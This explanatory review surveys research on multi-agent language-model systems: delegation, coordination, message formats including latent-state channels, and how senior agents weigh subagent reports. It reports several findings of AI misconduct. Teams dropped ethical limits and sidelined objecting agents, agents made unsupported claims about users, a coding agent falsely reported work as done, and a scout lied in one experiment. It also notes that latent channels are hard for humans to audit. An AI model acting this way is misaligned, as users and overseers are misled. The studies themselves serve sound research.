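A task often comes with limits that apply to all of it, such as a budget or a ban on certain methods. When a senior agent divides the task, it has to decide which subagents need to know about each limit. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents often dropped, narrowed or broadened limits such as price ceilings and approval requirements when they delegated tasks. They give no rates because they designed their study to identify kinds of failure, not to measure how common each one is.

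Limits on acceptable conduct can disappear in the same way. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running the same model. In each of its 12 tasks, a business goal conflicted with the published rules of conduct that Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow. In ten tasks, the agents wrote consulting proposals for problems that real companies had solved in ways that led US regulators to act against them. In the other two, they built a news recommender, for which false articles tended to attract more views, and software for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis at the lowest cost.

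Teams running Claude Opus 4.1 did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on the rules. People rated the ethics of 74 of the proposals without knowing their source, giving an average of 0.38 out of 1 to those from teams and 0.72 to those from single agents. Single agents also refused more tasks, but this explained only about 22% of the gap on the consulting tasks.

The transcripts suggest that dividing the work was partly responsible. Limits that the manager did not write into a subtask tended to disappear. Among the consulting agents, those with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, contributed without considering them. Some agents then stopped emailing the ones that had objected. In the news task, 30 of 50 single agents combined a language model's predictions with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for headlines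 in capital letters, while 37 of 50 teams relied on such predictions alone.

All the agents in a team had the same training, so the subagents had the rules but not the information about the wider purpose that would have shown that the rules applied. For example, an agent that only has to predict how many views an article will get may have no sign that the predictions will decide what the public reads. A senior agent could therefore pass on a subtask accurately and still leave out the fact that makes it objectionable. Adding the overall purpose and limits to every subtask, while changing nothing else, would test this explanation directly.

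Delegation does not always produce the gap. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the teams' shortfall in ethics scores fell from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consulting tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 on the hospital task, but stayed at 0.14 on the news task. Shen and colleagues found no general gap with GPT-4.1, whose single agents already scored poorly. Better training of individual agents can thus protect a team on some tasks but not others.

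### Messages that arrive but have no effect

Agents can also misjudge what other agents working on the same job know or intend. *CooperBench*, a benchmark for coding agents, found that their success rate fell by 30% on average when they worked together instead of alone. The agents sent vague or badly timed messages, broke commitments, and had wrong expectations about one another's plans.

Coordination is harder still when each agent serves a different person. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of such agents with a single coordinator that served everyone. Its 77 scenarios, 74 of which form the benchmark MAMUBench, cover four situations in which people share something limited: a computing budget, a queue of code changes, a clinic's calendar, and a group order or booking.

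In the group orders and bookings, one user makes a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. In 94–99% of the teams' completed orders and bookings, the agent that made the final commitment already had the request or had been sent it. But the request was in that agent's context when it committed only 47–67% of the time, because the agent could place the order before the software added the latest messages. Agents honoured the request 56–68% of the time when it was in their context and 19–36% of the time when it wasn't.

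Late delivery therefore explains only part of the problem. In 65–77% of episodes, depending on the model, agents in the teams also made at least one edit that went against the request, such as removing an item the user had asked for.

Paliskara and colleagues then changed the software in various ways and reran orders and bookings that had failed. The table shows how often the reruns fulfilled the requests.

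| Change | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead agent can place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| The agent must read all its messages before ordering | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| The same, plus notes on each item and confirmation by the user's agent | 78.9% | 72.0% |

Many attempts succeeded the second time with no change. After allowing for this, the gain from reading messages first was about 28 percentage points for Opus 5 and 32 for Sonnet 5. Putting one agent in charge of the order made no difference, probably because that agent can also order before it has read everything. Confirmation by the user's agent gives the group a chance to correct a misunderstanding, but its extra benefit is uncertain because the margins of error overlap.

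Agents also made claims about people that their information did not support. For example, an agent might say without evidence that its user was happy to share a dish. Such claims appeared in 58% of team episodes with Opus 5 and 53% with Sonnet 5. Opus 5 itself judged which claims were unsupported, and the researchers did not check its judgements against human ones. They also did not establish that these claims caused any of the failures. A false claim of this kind may be a guess rather than an attempt to mislead.

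At the clinic, agents often had the facts but did not act on them as the task required. Each agent represented a patient, and an urgent patient could get an appointment only if an agent moved a routine one. When the facts about a patient's condition were spread over several calls, Opus 5 teams handled 70% of cases successfully, while the coordinator handled 85%. But in 57% of the cases where the patient missed the deadline, the agent handling the booking already had every fact that made the case urgent. Opus 5 agents often booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

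The researchers then told the agents to insist on a same-day visit, to use information that came through other callers, and to book before ending the call. Across all the clinic scenarios, success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5, which shows that much of the apparent communication problem came from a priority that no one had stated clearly enough. These rates were higher than the coordinators', but the coordinators did not have the extra instructions, so the result does not show that teams are better.

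The queue of code changes, which closely resembles the release example, gave a similar result. Four agents each wanted their own user's fix included before a deadline, but there wasn't enough time for all the fixes. Teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 81% of the best possible value because they rarely put the most valuable fixes first. They achieved 97% when all the agents received the release manager's priority order and a lead agent told them which fix to drop. Opus 5 teams did about as well without the lead, as long as they knew the priority order.

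## Words, structured data and internal states as message formats

The misunderstandings described so far arose in messages written in words. Some researchers think words are part of the problem and have tried replacing them with fixed formats, invented symbols and the models' internal states.

### From internal states to words

A language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. For each token it reads, it looks up an embedding, a list of typically several thousand numbers. The model's layers then revise these numbers in turn, drawing on the rest of the text. A layer's output for one token is called a hidden state. From the final layer's hidden state for the last token, the model calculates a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats. When agents communicate in text, the receiving agent gets only the tokens and has to compute its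 own hidden states from them.

Choosing one of V tokens conveys at most log₂ V bits. With a vocabulary of 150,000, this is 17.2 bits per token, so the ceiling for a message of 64 tokens is

64 × log₂ 150,000 ≈ 1,100 bits.

Real messages carry far less than this ceiling, which assumes that every token is equally likely at every step. If only two words could plausibly come next, choosing between them conveys at most one bit.

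*Beyond Tokens* (Yingzhuo Liu, 2026), a survey of 18 works on exchanging internal states, puts the raw capacity of a single hidden state at more than 40,000 bits. A hidden state also reflects the words the model nearly chose. Suppose a subagent is writing a sentence about the cause of a crash, and its model gives "driver" a 55% chance of being the next word and "installer" a 40% chance. If the software picks "driver", the written message doesn't show how close the choice was.

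### The case against language

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, argue that this makes language a fundamentally poor channel between agents. Many internal states lead to the same text, so a receiver can only estimate the sender's state h. If ĥ is the estimate, they measure the total loss over all rounds as

L = Σₜ E‖hₜ − ĥₜ‖²,

and conclude that errors accumulate until the agents' behaviour diverges. They also argue that training a model to predict the next token does not teach it to keep track of roles and shared plans.

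The formula does not prove this much, because a sum of squares can only grow, whether or not the agents' decisions get worse. A receiver also rarely needs a copy of the sender's state. "Both failures occur only on Windows" can be enough for the release decision, whatever else the subagent's state contains, such as traces of the logs' layout. The 40,000 bits measure storage, not useful content. The model computes its hidden states from the text in its context, so by the data processing inequality they cannot contain more information about the right answer than that text does. A sender can also express uncertainty in words, for example by writing "probably the driver, possibly the installer".

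The handoff experiment somewhat supports the argument, since an internal state might have preserved details that the agents did not yet know were important. But the full written record also recovered much of that loss without a new channel.

### What fixed fields can and cannot do

A structured message has named fields that a program can check. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), every message has fields for its sender and receiver, an optional field for the message it answers, and one of eight types, such as "request", "inform" or "failure". The content is still in ordinary language. *MAS-PromptBench* (2026) also divides the content into labeled parts for status, evidence, confidence and next step.

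In the release example, a required field for affected platforms would make it hard for the subagent to leave out Windows by accident, since the software could send back a report with that field empty. A type label would keep the team lead from mistaking a suggestion for an order. But the software cannot detect that "Linux" in the platform field is wrong. The designer also has to foresee what will matter. If the form has fields only for the number of tests passed and failed, the subagent has nowhere to put the Windows finding. A comments field solves this, but the subagent is then writing prose again.

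Zeng compared formats in the relay chains that passed on 12 project facts. The format made little difference with the strong model. Prose messages written under an instruction to keep every fact and number retained 100% of the facts after six handoffs and used 143 tokens each. Messages in JSON, a common format of named fields, retained 99.8% and used 194 tokens each. The differences were larger with the very small model.

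| Format | Facts left after one handoff | After six |
|---|---|---|
| Prose with the instruction | 96.2% | 81.7% |
| JSON with six fixed fields | 80.0% | 75.3% |
| Subject–relation–object lines | 81.9% | 61.2% |
| Name–value lines | 76.5% | 62.3% |

The small model lost a fifth of the facts when it first converted the brief into JSON, but few after that. Zeng suggests that a fixed set of fields gives each fact a stable place, which would explain why name–value lines, whose names the agents could choose freely, did worse. The instructed prose still retained more facts than JSON at the end. If each format continued to lose facts at its own average rate, JSON would overtake the prose after nine or ten handoffs.

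Requiring structured output can also make a model reason less well. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found that asking for formats such as JSON substantially lowered the performance of open-weight models, whose parameters are public. Most of the loss came from the request itself rather than from software that makes the output fit the format. Letting the model reason freely and format the result afterwards recovered most of the lost performance, and most recent closed models lost little or nothing. The size of the effect is disputed. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

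The better format for messages between agents also depends on the model. In *CypherMAS* (2026), a test of whether agents route messages correctly, seven of eleven models succeeded more often with free text than with strict tool-based messages, and four succeeded less often. Free text raised Qwen3.5-9B's success rate from 1% to 48% when the agents were arranged around a hub. When they were arranged in a chain, free text more than halved the number of model calls for GLM-5.2 but roughly doubled it for Qwen3.6-27B, because wordy requests led to more requests for confirmation.

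### Invented symbols

Agents can also save tokens by using a denser code, like the hexadecimal digits that fitted a manual into a short message. Pei, Huang and Wang (2026), in *When LLMs Develop Languages*, had models invent such codes. They showed a model between 200 and 2,000 solved problems and asked it for a compact language with its own symbols, grammar and rules. The model produced hundreds of candidates and tried them on new problems. The software selected the answers that were correct and short, and the model used them to write the next generation of languages. After five generations, the model could choose one or more languages for each new question.

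The table shows accuracy and average tokens written per question for Qwen3-8B. The middle column is for Sketch-of-Thought, which prompts the model to reason tersely.

| Questions | Ordinary reasoning | Terse reasoning | Invented languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 90.9%, 243 tokens | 90.3%, 107 tokens | 91.2%, 89 tokens |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 87.2%, 878 tokens | 81.3%, 294 tokens | 86.8%, 257 tokens |
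| Expert-level science (GPQA) | 49.1%, 1,085 tokens | 45.2%, 228 tokens | 47.7%, 228 tokens |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 46.1%, 4,234 tokens | 38.0%, 2,637 tokens | 43.7%, 2,361 tokens |

On the harder questions, the invented languages avoided most of the accuracy loss that came with terse reasoning. The token counts exclude the description of each language, which is 500 to 2,000 tokens long and which the model has to read before using the language. Reading takes less computation than writing, and software can store the processed description for reuse, but the real saving is still smaller than the table shows. Developing the languages also took several days on eight graphics processors.

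These results are mainly about how briefly a model can reason, not how well it can inform another agent. Pei and colleagues derive a lower bound that makes the difference clear. To answer a question with n possible answers and an error rate of δ, the text must supply at least

H(Y) − h(δ) − δ log₂(n − 1)

bits, where H(Y) is the initial uncertainty about the answer and h(δ) is the entropy of an event with probability δ. For four equally likely answers and 90% accuracy, this is 2 − 0.47 − 0.16, or about 1.4 bits. One token could carry that. The other few hundred presumably help the model work out the answer, and a receiver that needs only the answer could do without them.

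Pei and colleagues acknowledge that people may find the symbols harder to check than ordinary prose. They suggest having a smaller model write a readable explanation at the end, but that explanation could leave out or misstate a step.

### Sending internal states

In latent communication, agents send each other numbers from inside the model instead of words. Yingzhuo Liu distinguishes three main kinds. The simplest methods send embeddings. One of them, CIPHER, averages the embeddings of all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, so the message would still reflect that "driver" and "installer" were almost equally likely. Other methods send hidden states, which also reflect the model's processing of the context.

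The largest messages are KV caches, which store attention data. As a model reads, each layer calculates a key and a value for every token. The key determines how strongly later tokens draw on that token, and the value is the information they take from it. The software stores both in the cache so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. A model that receives this cache can continue almost as if it had read the sender's context itself.

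More data does not necessarily mean a more useful message, because the receiver may be unable to interpret it. Sending a cache saves time only if

time saved > set-up time + size/bandwidth + alignment time + insertion time.

A long document on one machine is more likely to meet this condition than a short prompt sent over a slow network. The survey finds no general advantage over text.

### StateBridge, step by step

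*StateBridge* sends hidden states without extra training, and tests this in a chain of four agents running the same model: a planner, a critic, a refiner and a judge that gives the final answer.

The sender writes its message as usual. The software then discards any private reasoning and keeps the final-layer hidden states of the message's last 64 tokens. Because a token's hidden state can reflect the text before it, these states may also contain information from earlier in the message.

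The receiver can't use these states directly, because a model expects embeddings at its input. In Qwen3-4B, the final hidden states are about 140 times as long as embeddings, when both are treated as vectors. The software therefore looks up the embeddings of the same 64 tokens as a reference. It centres both sets of points on zero and rescales each so that it spreads equally in all directions, a step called whitening. If S and R are the whitened states and embeddings, it then finds the rotation Q that minimises

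‖SQ − R‖², subject to QᵀQ = I.

The software applies this rotation, then scales and shifts the points to match the embeddings. It sets each vector to the average length of an embedding and moves it 30% of the way towards the nearest real token. It then places the 64 vectors before the receiver's prompt, where the model processes them like ordinary words. The receiver also gets the original question as text.

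The table gives average scores. The first two models answered five sets of questions, and the last two answered eight. The LatentMAS method passes on the KV cache.

| Model | One agent | Text | LatentMAS | StateBridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 71.6% | 78.9% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| OLMo3-7B | 71.8% | 73.9% | 55.1% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 70.2% | 71.8% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.9% | 78.1% | 76.4% | 81.0% |

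StateBridge outperformed text by three to four points on average, but did worse on school mathematics with the two larger Qwen models. Replacing the vectors with random noise lowered Qwen3-4B's average to 48.8%, so extra input alone does not explain the gain.

It is less clear whether the gain comes from information that words cannot carry. Whitening turns any triangle into an equilateral one, so a rotation (or reflection) can then lay any triangle exactly on any other. The same is true of 64 points in a space with thousands of dimensions. If the software aligned each message separately, the result would be almost identical to the embeddings of the last 64 tokens, so the receiver would in effect be reading text. More than the text could survive if the software aligned many messages together, which is possible because it computes the alignment once per batch. One result suggests this, since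 another fitting method that should also nearly reproduce the tokens of a single message scored only 74.9%. Sending the last 64 tokens as ordinary text would be a direct test, but *StateBridge* does not report one.

The paper also gives no running times. The sender still has to write the whole message, so any time saved must come from the receiver reading 64 vectors instead of a longer text. However, the method needs much less memory than passing on a full KV cache.

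### Does the receiver use the content?

Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, tested LatentMAS by swapping messages between questions. On competition mathematics, Qwen3-4B gained 15 points from the right message and 8.3 from a message about a different problem. Qwen3-8B gained 10 points from the right message and 8.1 from a swapped one. Much of the benefit therefore did not come from information about the problem, though the exact share is uncertain because the tests used only 60 and 40 problems. On school mathematics with Qwen3-4B, a message about another problem lowered accuracy by 6.2 points and the right content added back 5.2, so the overall effect appeared close to zero.

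*Beyond Final Accuracy* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared formats more directly. Several copies of Qwen3-4B answered each question independently, then each revised its answer after receiving a message from another. The table shows results on medical exam questions, with adapted versions of the two latent methods. The second column covers cases where only the sender was right at first, and the third covers cases where only the receiver was.

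| Message | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers kept | Estimated overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9% | 98.3% | 70.3% |
| Full text | 80.2% | 42.2% | 70.9% |
| StateBridge | 54.3% | 71.6% | 71.1% |
| LatentMAS | 69.8% | 32.8% | 69.9% |

Overall accuracy was almost the same in every row. Agents changed their answers more often with full text than with StateBridge, both from wrong to right and from right to wrong. In the StateBridge paper, which used a chain of four agents, StateBridge scored five points higher than text on the same exam, so that lead may depend on how the agents work together.

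### Models from different developers

Almost any two models can exchange messages in words, but internal states usually don't transfer between models. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) passes KV caches between Qwen3 models of different sizes without training. The method requires caches with matching dimensions, and the experiments covered only models that split text into tokens the same way.

Models from different developers often split the same text into different tokens. Yun, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill-Free Cross-Family KV Cache Transfer for Heterogeneous Multi-Agent LLMs*, give the example of "unbelievable", which is one token for Qwen3 and three for Ministral-3. Matching the caches token by token then pairs the wrong parts of the text. The models also have different numbers of layers. The paper's method matches tokens that end at the same character, combines data from several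 layers, and adjusts the result so that the receiver's attention behaves as if the receiver had processed the text itself.

When Llama-3.1-8B passed school mathematics problems to Qwen3-4B, the new method scored 70.7%, compared with less than 2% for two earlier methods and 90.1% when Qwen read the text. The gap between the new method and text was less than one point when Ministral-3-14B passed the problems to Qwen. In a group discussion of hidden-profile tasks, the new method and text had similarly low scores (30.6% and 29.2%). The new method's main advantage is speed. With 32,000 tokens of context, passing the cache from Llama to Ministral was 10.7 times faster than having Ministral read the text.

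Each pair of models needs its own conversion in each direction, and the builder needs access to both models' internal states. A company that rents a closed model through a text-only interface cannot use these methods.

### What people can still read

An engineer who wants to know where the Windows finding disappeared can search messages written in words. If the agents sent hidden states or caches instead, the engineer would need a second model to interpret the numbers.

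Such tools work in simple cases. *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (2026) trained a reader to extract facts from KV caches passed between two copies of Qwen3-4B, and 99.5% of its answers were correct. The reader also compared each cache with a public statement of what the message was supposed to convey. It detected 93.1% of the messages whose content had been swapped and wrongly flagged about 5% of the others. But the data consisted of 2,000 groups of synthetic messages about known kinds of facts, and a reader trained on them may miss information that nobody thought to look for.

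Yingzhuo Liu recommends sending a short readable statement alongside the internal data when people need to check the work. The software would have to bind the two, since checking the text alone can miss tampering with the cache.

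## How senior agents weigh the reports they receive

A report affects the outcome only through what the senior agent does with it. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines three duties of a senior agent. The agent should weigh reports by the strength of their evidence instead of counting how many agree, verify the claims it relies on, and, when it passes findings on, include the limits that came with them, such as a small sample.

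A correct decision does not prove that an agent met these duties. Suppose three subagents write that the new version looks ready, and a fourth attaches the log of a crash on Windows. The top agent releases the version because three reports outnumber one, and the crash turns out to come from a faulty test machine. The decision was right, but the top agent would have made the same one if the new version had caused the crash. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) describes a similar problem in handoffs. Permission checks stopped most forbidden actions, but the safety findings in the handoff notes remained as weak as before, and the acceptable result hid that weakness.

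To find out whether an agent weighs its reports, researchers have to change the reports and see whether its decision changes. Xie and colleagues did this in RI-Bench, a benchmark that ran eight models through 12,392 episodes based on three real institutions. The models played a chair at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, who has to weigh reviewers' arguments; a US Supreme Court judge, who has to check lawyers' claims against the record; and the chair of a UK parliamentary committee, who has to report what witnesses said. The cases came from public records, but the researchers wrote or altered the reviews, arguments and testimony in advance. Each model worked once with only a role and a task, and once with a list of the role's duties as well.

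The agents could search and read the files but not change them. In the median episode the agent opened every file, so unread reports did not cause most of the failures.

### Following a majority

The main peer-review test used 118 papers that ICLR had clearly accepted or rejected. An area-chair agent read the paper, four reviews and the authors' reply, then wrote a recommendation. A program-chair agent read the same material and the recommendation, then made the decision. Three of the reviews were generic and argued against ICLR's actual decision. The fourth argued for it and cited specific details of the paper. The program chair sided with the three generic reviews in 20% to 71% of decisions, depending on the model.

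Not all of this was due to the majority, because an agent can also disagree with ICLR after reading the paper for itself. The first column of the table shows how often each model disagreed when it saw no reviews. The last two columns come from the parliamentary test.

| Model | Disagreed with ICLR, paper only | Followed generic majority | Followed it, with duties listed | Dropped witnesses' limits | Dropped them, with duties listed |
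|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 20% | 20% | 19% | 20% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35% | 51% | 25% | 34% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 40% | 47% | 30% | 44% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 36% | 50% | 36% | 45% | 33% |
| GLM-5.3 | 25% | 71% | 33% | 57% | 34% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 29% | 43% | 23% | 65% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 42% | 66% | 27% | 60% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21% | 38% | 29% | 48% | 29% |

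Claude Opus 5 disagreed with ICLR's decisions no more often when given the generic majority than when given no reviews. For GLM-5.3, the reviews raised the rate of disagreement by 47 percentage points. The average increase across all eight models was 17 points. General ability does not explain these differences well, since GLM-5.3 ranks third of the eight on an independent capability index.

Removing every numerical score from the reviews hardly changed the results, so the text was enough to sway the agents. When two specific reviews disagreed with two generic ones, the agents favoured the specific side. They followed it 51% of the time when it opposed ICLR's decision, whereas they reached the same verdict 31% of the time from the paper alone. But enough generic reviews could outweigh a specific one. In a smaller test with four models and 30 papers, agents sided against a single specific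 review 28% of the time when two generic reviews opposed it, 53% when three did, and 62% when four did.

Following the majority may not have been a mistake. In a small pilot, two machine-learning researchers checked reviews of four of the papers. Both found that the specific reviewer's points were accurate more often than a generic reviewer's. But one judged the three generic reviews together better grounded than the single specific one for all four papers, and the other did so for three. ICLR's own decision is also a reference point rather than proof of a paper's quality. The results are therefore better evidence that the number of reviewers on each side influences these agents than that the agents decided wrongly.

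### Why a second chair changed so little

The program chair was supposed to catch bad recommendations. Without the list of duties, it agreed with the area chair in 933 of 944 decisions, so almost every recommendation that followed the generic majority became final.

One likely reason is that the program chair had no new evidence. It read the same paper and reviews as the area chair, and it could not question the area chair or the reviewers. Both chairs also apparently ran on the same model, so arguments that persuaded the area chair would tend to persuade the program chair. The recommendation may itself have influenced the program chair by giving it a finished argument for one side.

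The experiment cannot separate these explanations. A program chair that carefully reread everything could still have agreed 933 times if it shared the area chair's tendencies. Withholding the area chair's recommendation from some program chairs, or giving them one that argued for the opposite decision, would show how much program chairs rely on it.

Giving the program chair a list of duties made it only slightly more independent, although one duty was to override recommendations based only on vote counts. The program chair agreed with the area chair in 891 of 939 decisions, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B accounted for 28 of the 48 disagreements. The area chairs had also received a list of duties and followed the generic majority less often, so the program chairs had fewer poor recommendations to override.

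### False facts and missing limits

The judges did much better. In each of 120 Supreme Court cases, the researchers put one false statement into a lawyer's argument, usually about what the lower court had decided, and left the official record correct. The judges repeated the false statement as fact in 111 of 3,832 rulings (2.9%). The true rate may be lower, because human readers confirmed only 5 of the 15 such rulings they checked.

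The task made this kind of error easy to avoid. The instructions told the judge to first state what the lower court had held, which directed it to the part of the record that contradicted most of the false statements. The models may also have known some of the cases from their training. Real reports can be harder to verify. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that combined two versions of a program, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded the work to the wrong place, so it never delivered the change the user had asked for, and a senior agent that reran only the tests would not have found the error.

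Most judges stated the correct fact without mentioning that a lawyer had got it wrong. Without the list of duties, only 9% of rulings pointed out the error and rejected it. In a system of agents, pointing out an error also warns others to check the next report from the subagent that made it.

Language models acting as committee chairs often left out the limits on witnesses' claims. The researchers took one factual claim from each of two opposing witnesses in 120 inquiries and added two limits to it, such as a small sample and a restriction to one region. When chairs cited a claim, they omitted both limits 47% of the time on average, with rates from 20% to 65% depending on the model. If a team lead did this, it would shorten "no crashes in 50 tests, on Linux only" to "no crashes", and the top agent could not tell that nobody had tested the software on Windows.

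This measure misses some losses. It did not count a claim as a failure if the claim kept one of its two limits or if the chair never cited it, and more than half of the claims were never cited. People also disagree about what counts as keeping a limit. Three human readers' estimates of the loss in the same sample of reports ranged from 14% to 85%. The differences between models are therefore more reliable than the rates.

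Models also drop the limits on claims when they summarise research. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) examined 4,900 summaries from ten models and found a tendency to overgeneralise, which seemed to be getting worse over time for most of the models. One remedy is to attach the limits to each claim as separate data. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that chains of five agents made fewer unsupported additions when they passed on each claim with its source, evidence and a label for how well the evidence supported it than when they passed on text alone.

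### What a list of duties changes

RI-Bench gave agents short, direct lists of duties. An area chair's duties, for example, included judging arguments by the quality of their evidence and not counting votes. With these lists, agents followed the generic majority in 28% of decisions, down from 48% without them. Judges pointed out the lawyer's error in 25% of rulings, up from 9%, but adopted the error about as often as before.

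With the list, chairs left out both of a witness's limits in 33% of cited claims, compared with 47% without it. They also cited more claims with the list, so part of this drop could have come from citing different ones. But among the 723 claims that chairs cited both with and without the list, the rate still fell from 46% to 33%. The benefit can depend on the software around the model. On 20 difficult inquiries, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with the list left out both limits in 19 of 26 cited claims when it ran in one agent program and in 10 of 32 in another.

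The lists' instruction to resist majorities also made agents reject some well-argued ones. In a control condition, three specific reviews supported ICLR's decision and one generic review opposed it. Agents sided with the majority 99% of the time without the list and 91% with it. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 99% to 84%.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often majorities mislead. Suppose a system met only these two kinds of case, and ICLR's decisions were correct. If q is the share of cases with a misleading majority, the list would change accuracy by

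20q − 8(1 − q)

percentage points. This is positive only if q is above about 29%. A builder whose subagents are usually right could therefore make decisions worse by telling the senior agent to distrust agreement.

### The lying scout

Agents sometimes have good reason to distrust a source. In an experiment by Anthropic, a listener agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it could not see. Its only information came from four scouts, which were simple scripts, not models. Each scout reported on part of the world, and the parts overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decisions. The experimenters never told the listener that a scout might be unreliable.

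Overlap between the scouts' reports made it possible to identify the liar. Suppose one scout reports that traffic on the northern road is fast and another that it is slow. The listener can conclude only that one of them is wrong. If a third scout also reports slow traffic, the listener can suspect the first and give less weight to its later reports, including those that no other scout can confirm.

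Anthropic compared the listeners with two fixed policies. The first trusted every scout and averaged their reports. The second ignored the liar as soon as two other scouts had contradicted it. As the liar lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of Claude Sonnet models fell to 62%. Newer models generally closed more of the gap between naive trust and perfect knowledge of who was lying.

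The test favoured the listener in two ways. The other three scouts were always honest, so a scout that two others contradicted had to be the liar. The liar also gave false reports at a fixed rate. A sender that lied only about the most important decision would leave far fewer contradictions to notice.

### Why more scepticism is not the answer

Making senior agents more sceptical can help them catch a lying scout, but it can also lead them to dismiss an honest subagent. If two subagents assume that failures on Windows are accidental and a third has reproduced them, a sceptical senior agent may dismiss the third because the other two contradict it. Hidden-profile tasks also require a group to accept a fact that only one member knows. Anthropic therefore argues that no single level of trust can solve both problems.

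He, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Minority Sentinel*, provide figures that show the difficulty. Three older models debated 1,754 questions and ended up split two to one on 686 of them. The lone agent was right in 175 of these splits, and by the paper's count the majority was right in the other 511. Suppose a senior agent sided with the lone agent in a share d of the splits, chosen without regard to the arguments. The expected change in the number of correct answers would be

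175d − 511d = −336d.

Always trusting the lone agent over the majority would lower accuracy by 19 percentage points, but ignoring it would lose all 175 of its correct answers. A senior agent improves accuracy only if it can identify cases in which the lone agent is more likely to be right than the majority. GPT-4o could not do this well enough when it judged the debates, overturning the majority correctly 70 times and wrongly 94 times.

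Asking a model to think more carefully often changes how easily it is persuaded without making it more selective. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, showed four small models the answers of six simulated peers. The models abandoned 16% of their correct answers when the peers were split and 63% when all six gave the same wrong answer. Unanimously correct peers had a much smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers that the models corrected from 33% to 52%. The questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder, so the comparison is not quite even. Adding a prompt to reflect made the models less willing to change their answers, whether the peers were right or wrong.

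Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested whether a model uses its ability to spot bad evidence when it combines several reports. In one scenario, four sources in a workplace chat disagreed about how many customers a company keeps, and one of them reported a margin of error more than 50 times too small for its sample. Claude Opus 4.5 always identified this flaw when it reviewed the claim alone. When it combined all four sources, it gave the claim almost as much weight as one with valid statistics. Across three such scenarios, the weights were 0.67 for impossible statistics and 0.68 for valid ones, on a scale where 0 means adopting the other sources' average and 1 means adopting the figure from the source being tested.

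A checklist naming the exact statistical tests lowered these weights to 0.28 and 0.50. Pradhan and Goley call the effect blanket scepticism, because trust in the valid statistics fell too. But the weight of the impossible statistics fell about twice as far, so the checklist did help Opus 4.5 tell the two kinds apart. It did not help Qwen 32B, where trust in both kinds rose.

A model can identify the more reliable of two sources and still not use that information when choosing between their reports. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models conflicting reports from two sources, one of which had been right more often in the past. They then swapped the two track records and measured how often each model's choice changed with them. Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Sol both identified the more reliable source at least 99.5% of the time. Swapping the records completely reversed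 GPT-6 Sol's choices but had no net effect on Qwen's.

GPT-5.4 responded strongly to whether several reports came from independent observations or repeated the same one, but GPT-6 Sol hardly did. This matters when a senior agent counts reports, because three subagents that all read the same faulty log supply only one piece of evidence. In two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models, adding an explicit rule for weighing evidence to an organised record of that evidence increased the effect of reporters' track records by 39 and 47 percentage points.

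A senior agent can also look for the point where the reports disagree. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, built a system that arranges several agents' reasoning as a tree and has an auditor compare only the steps where the branches diverge. On school mathematics problems that the majority got wrong and a minority got right, the auditor chose the right answer 65% of the time, compared with 7% for a model that judged the full arguments. When the majority was right, the auditor kept its answer 97% of the time, compared with 90% for the other model. The agents were small models, and on harder competition problems the auditor's advantage in recovering minority answers was much smaller (82% against 73%). In the release example, the top agent would use this method to focus on whether the crash happens again on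 another Windows machine.

### Sending work back

A senior agent that doubts a report can also send it back. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) tested whether this power improves the result. Teams of five agents (a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager) wrote business reports on 43 laptops, using specifications and customer reviews. Two teams covered each laptop. One team's manager could send work back up to twice, while the other's could only comment. The same models filled the same roles in both teams, but only the manager that could send work back reviewed its team's whole record.

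Five models scored the reports on a five-point scale, and reports from teams without the power scored about 0.09 points higher for both usefulness and clarity. People might not notice such a small difference. Two human raters compared the reports for 20 of the laptops and preferred the one from the team without the power in 21 of 39 decided comparisons, which is close to chance. Teams with the power used 51.5% more tokens.

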